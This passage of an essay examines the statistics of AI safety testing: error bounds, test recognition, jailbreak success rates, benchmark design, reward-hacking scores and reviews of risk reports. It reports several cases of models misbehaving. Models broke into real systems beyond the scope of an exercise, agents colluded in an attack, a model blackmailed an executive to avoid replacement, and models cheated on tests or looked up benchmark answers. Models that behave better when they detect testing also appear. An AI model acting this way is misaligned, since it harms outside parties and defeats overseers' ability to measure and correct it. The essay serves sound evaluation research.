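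The upper bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a monitor catches only 60% of failures, 300 runs with no alarm provide only as much evidence as 180 runs with perfect detection, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.7%. UK AISI therefore describes the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. CAISI says its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

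Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident for a different reason. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It had used an AI agent to identify tests that might have had internet access, but the agent overlooked some. Anthropic came across the transcripts of those tests in August 2026 while assembling data for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

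Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and incidents Anthropic already knew about may be easier to find than others. Four in 481 million isn't a useful incident rate either, because many of those transcripts came from tests in which a model had no way to reach an outside system.

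### Runs that aren't independent or representative

The 3/n rule applies when each run is an independent, random draw from the situations of interest. Suppose the 300 clean runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the tester has only 30 observations, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking benchmark. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Because the agents were reading each other's messages, the incident can't be treated as 1,200 independent runs with a 58% failure rate. A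 thousand runs of isolated agents without a failure would not have predicted the attack.

The choice of test situations matters even more. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK AISI hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), affecting real people and organisations. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% doesn't apply to ordinary users.

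Suppose that one task in 100,000 resembles this exercise and that the model behaves perfectly on all the others. The overall rate is then about two in a million. A random sample of 30,000 tasks would have only a 26% chance of including even one task of the dangerous kind. Testers therefore go looking for dangerous situations, and they need a second figure to get back to an overall rate:

overall rate = sum over situations of (share of use × rate within the situation)

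Tests can estimate the rate within a situation, but that situation's share of use has to come from data on how people use the model. Neither figure exists for situations that nobody has thought of.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is an influence quantity in the GUM's broad sense. It is more like the temperature of the metal rod than that of the micrometer, because it changes the behaviour being measured and not just the reading. The measurand should therefore be the model's behaviour when it believes its actions are real.

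Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes even identified the specific benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

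Models can behave very differently when they say they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models working for a fictional company had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation seemed real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* splits the same model's runs this way to study cheating on a programming task.

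These comparisons don't prove that recognition caused the difference, since the model may say "this is a test" mainly in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. It may also recognise a test without saying so. A cleaner experiment would hint to the model, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, that it is being tested. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask that claims about test recognition state the conditions, the scoring procedure and the number of cases behind each percentage.

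More runs can't remove this error. If a model recognises a fraction w of tests, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't, then

observed rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. The observed rate of misbehaviour is then 0.2%, one-fifth of the rate in real use. With 100,000 runs, the 95% interval is 0.17% to 0.23%, which is very precise but excludes the real rate of 1%. If 300 runs show no misbehaviour, only the 60 that the model didn't recognise are informative, so the upper bound on the rate in real use is 5% instead of 1%. If the model recognised all 300, they would set no bound on its behaviour in real use.

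This uncertainty is behind a disagreement over the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. The lower rate of aggressive behavior can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce it.

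### When can attack success rates be compared?

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the jailbreak worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often can't support the comparisons researchers draw from them.

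Their main example is an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The rival method refined each request over 500 steps, then took one reply. The paper's own method collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. An attack that works on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The 89% figure is therefore close to a pass@392, while the 31% figure is a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

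They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of those methods may have come from repeated tries.

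Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such requests gets a worse safety score, even though answering them is reasonable.

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, grader errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ. In one of their calculations, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, giving a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, giving 46%. Each model therefore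 needs its own correction for grader error.

Cheating rates have a similar problem with denominators. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating and contrasted this with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures. In Kouremetis's data, models passed 41.5% of attempts but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all attempts. That is about 50 times the 0.3% rate, whereas comparing 37.1% with 0.3% gives a ratio of more than 120. The gap is still very large, though the audits covered different models and tasks.

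Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify what counts as success, which requests the success rate covers and what the attacker may do. Ulurmak and Kurban also want them to fix the number of attempts in advance. Testers who only want to find weaknesses don't need to do any of this, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 143 (68%) test only isolated, single-turn exchanges. Such a benchmark can't detect a model that gives in after an hour of persuasion, or an agent that starts cheating on its fortieth step. Of the 210, 81% cover only known kinds of risk and 79% rely mainly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The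 reviewers say that their counts show trends and aren't exact.

They also found that few of the benchmarks attempt traceable calibration, which would connect a score to something outside the benchmark. Without that connection, nobody knows whether halving a toxicity score means users see half as much harm. They name MEDFAIR as the exception because it links measures of fairness in medical AI to established measures of clinical performance. This link is still looser than traceability in metrology, which requires a chain of calibrations, each with a documented uncertainty.

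Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real conversations, which gives that kind's contribution to the overall failure rate. They illustrate this with an old model, Claude 3 Haiku. The last column below is recalculated from their figures.

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
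|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The paper's results for the last two rows, about 11,500 and 1,200, don't follow from its inputs. The main point still holds after correction, since refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to exposures that differ by a factor of more than 800. The calculation assumes that real queries in a category resemble the benchmark's prompts. Real questions about sex are probably much milder on average, in which case many of the 9,000 "failures" would be appropriate answers.

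An exposure figure also depends partly on how much people use the model. In the researchers' trial benchmark on teenage mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave substandard replies equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times larger for Sol, mostly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The burden estimate may be the right figure for a health ministry, but a parent choosing between the two products needs the failure rate.

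### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a benchmark of *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was asked to free some disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

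OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Faisal gives a confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1% and an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval this wide. If we assume the same effective number of runs for the other models and use the usual standard error formula for a pass rate, the gaps between models compare with the differences expected by chance as follows.

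| Models compared | Cheating rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 3.0 |
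| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 8.0% and 50.9% | 8.9 |

A gap between two models must be about 2 standard errors to be significant on its own, and about 3.65 after a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs. The benchmark clearly separates models that rarely cheat from those that cheat half the time. It doesn't establish an order among the leaders, and it only weakly supports the headline that Astra cheats least. These estimates are rough and ignore that all the models faced the same scenarios. Gray Swan publishes its data, so readers could compare models scenario by scenario, which might resolve some of the closer pairs.

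The 25 scenarios aren't a random sample of anyone's work, so the 0.8% isn't the chance that Astra will cheat on a customer's next task. An average of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, replacing that one scenario could change the score from 4% to 0%. Keeping the scenarios private protects them from contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

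Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the wording of the prompt. MIRI quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In Kouremetis's hacking tests, the strictest of the three prompts cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four of the models appeared to cheat more under that prompt, but with only 23 attempts per prompt, chance could explain some of those increases.

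Sometimes the instructions don't make clear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of its ability to play chess and left a chess engine within reach. The model used the engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and the model used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs without engine use exclude only rates above 45%, but that is enough to show a real change from 20 out of 20. With the first prompt, two graders could reasonably disagree about whether the model had cheated. More runs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, because it is definitional.

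### Would the test have registered a higher risk?

Developers combine many such tests into an overall judgment. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

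That last doubt is about what the method would report if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is. If a method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a report of "low" only reduces the chance of high risk to 7.6%. If the method reported "low" only 10% of the time when the risk was high, a report with the same wording would reduce that chance to 1.2%.

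Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to small wording changes but didn't change the conclusions. Anthropic concedes part of the criticism in the report's list of limitations, where it acknowledges that test recognition may be more common than it believes and that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

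An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities also has to be made again as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had received much more non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

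Anthropic could test its methods with known samples, as a chemist would, by training some models to be misaligned and checking whether evaluators who don't know which ones they are can find them. If the evaluators found all 20 such models, the 3/n rule would apply to their misses, and they might still overlook up to 14% of models like those. Misalignment that arises by accident could be harder to find than deliberately trained misalignment, so the true miss rate might be higher.
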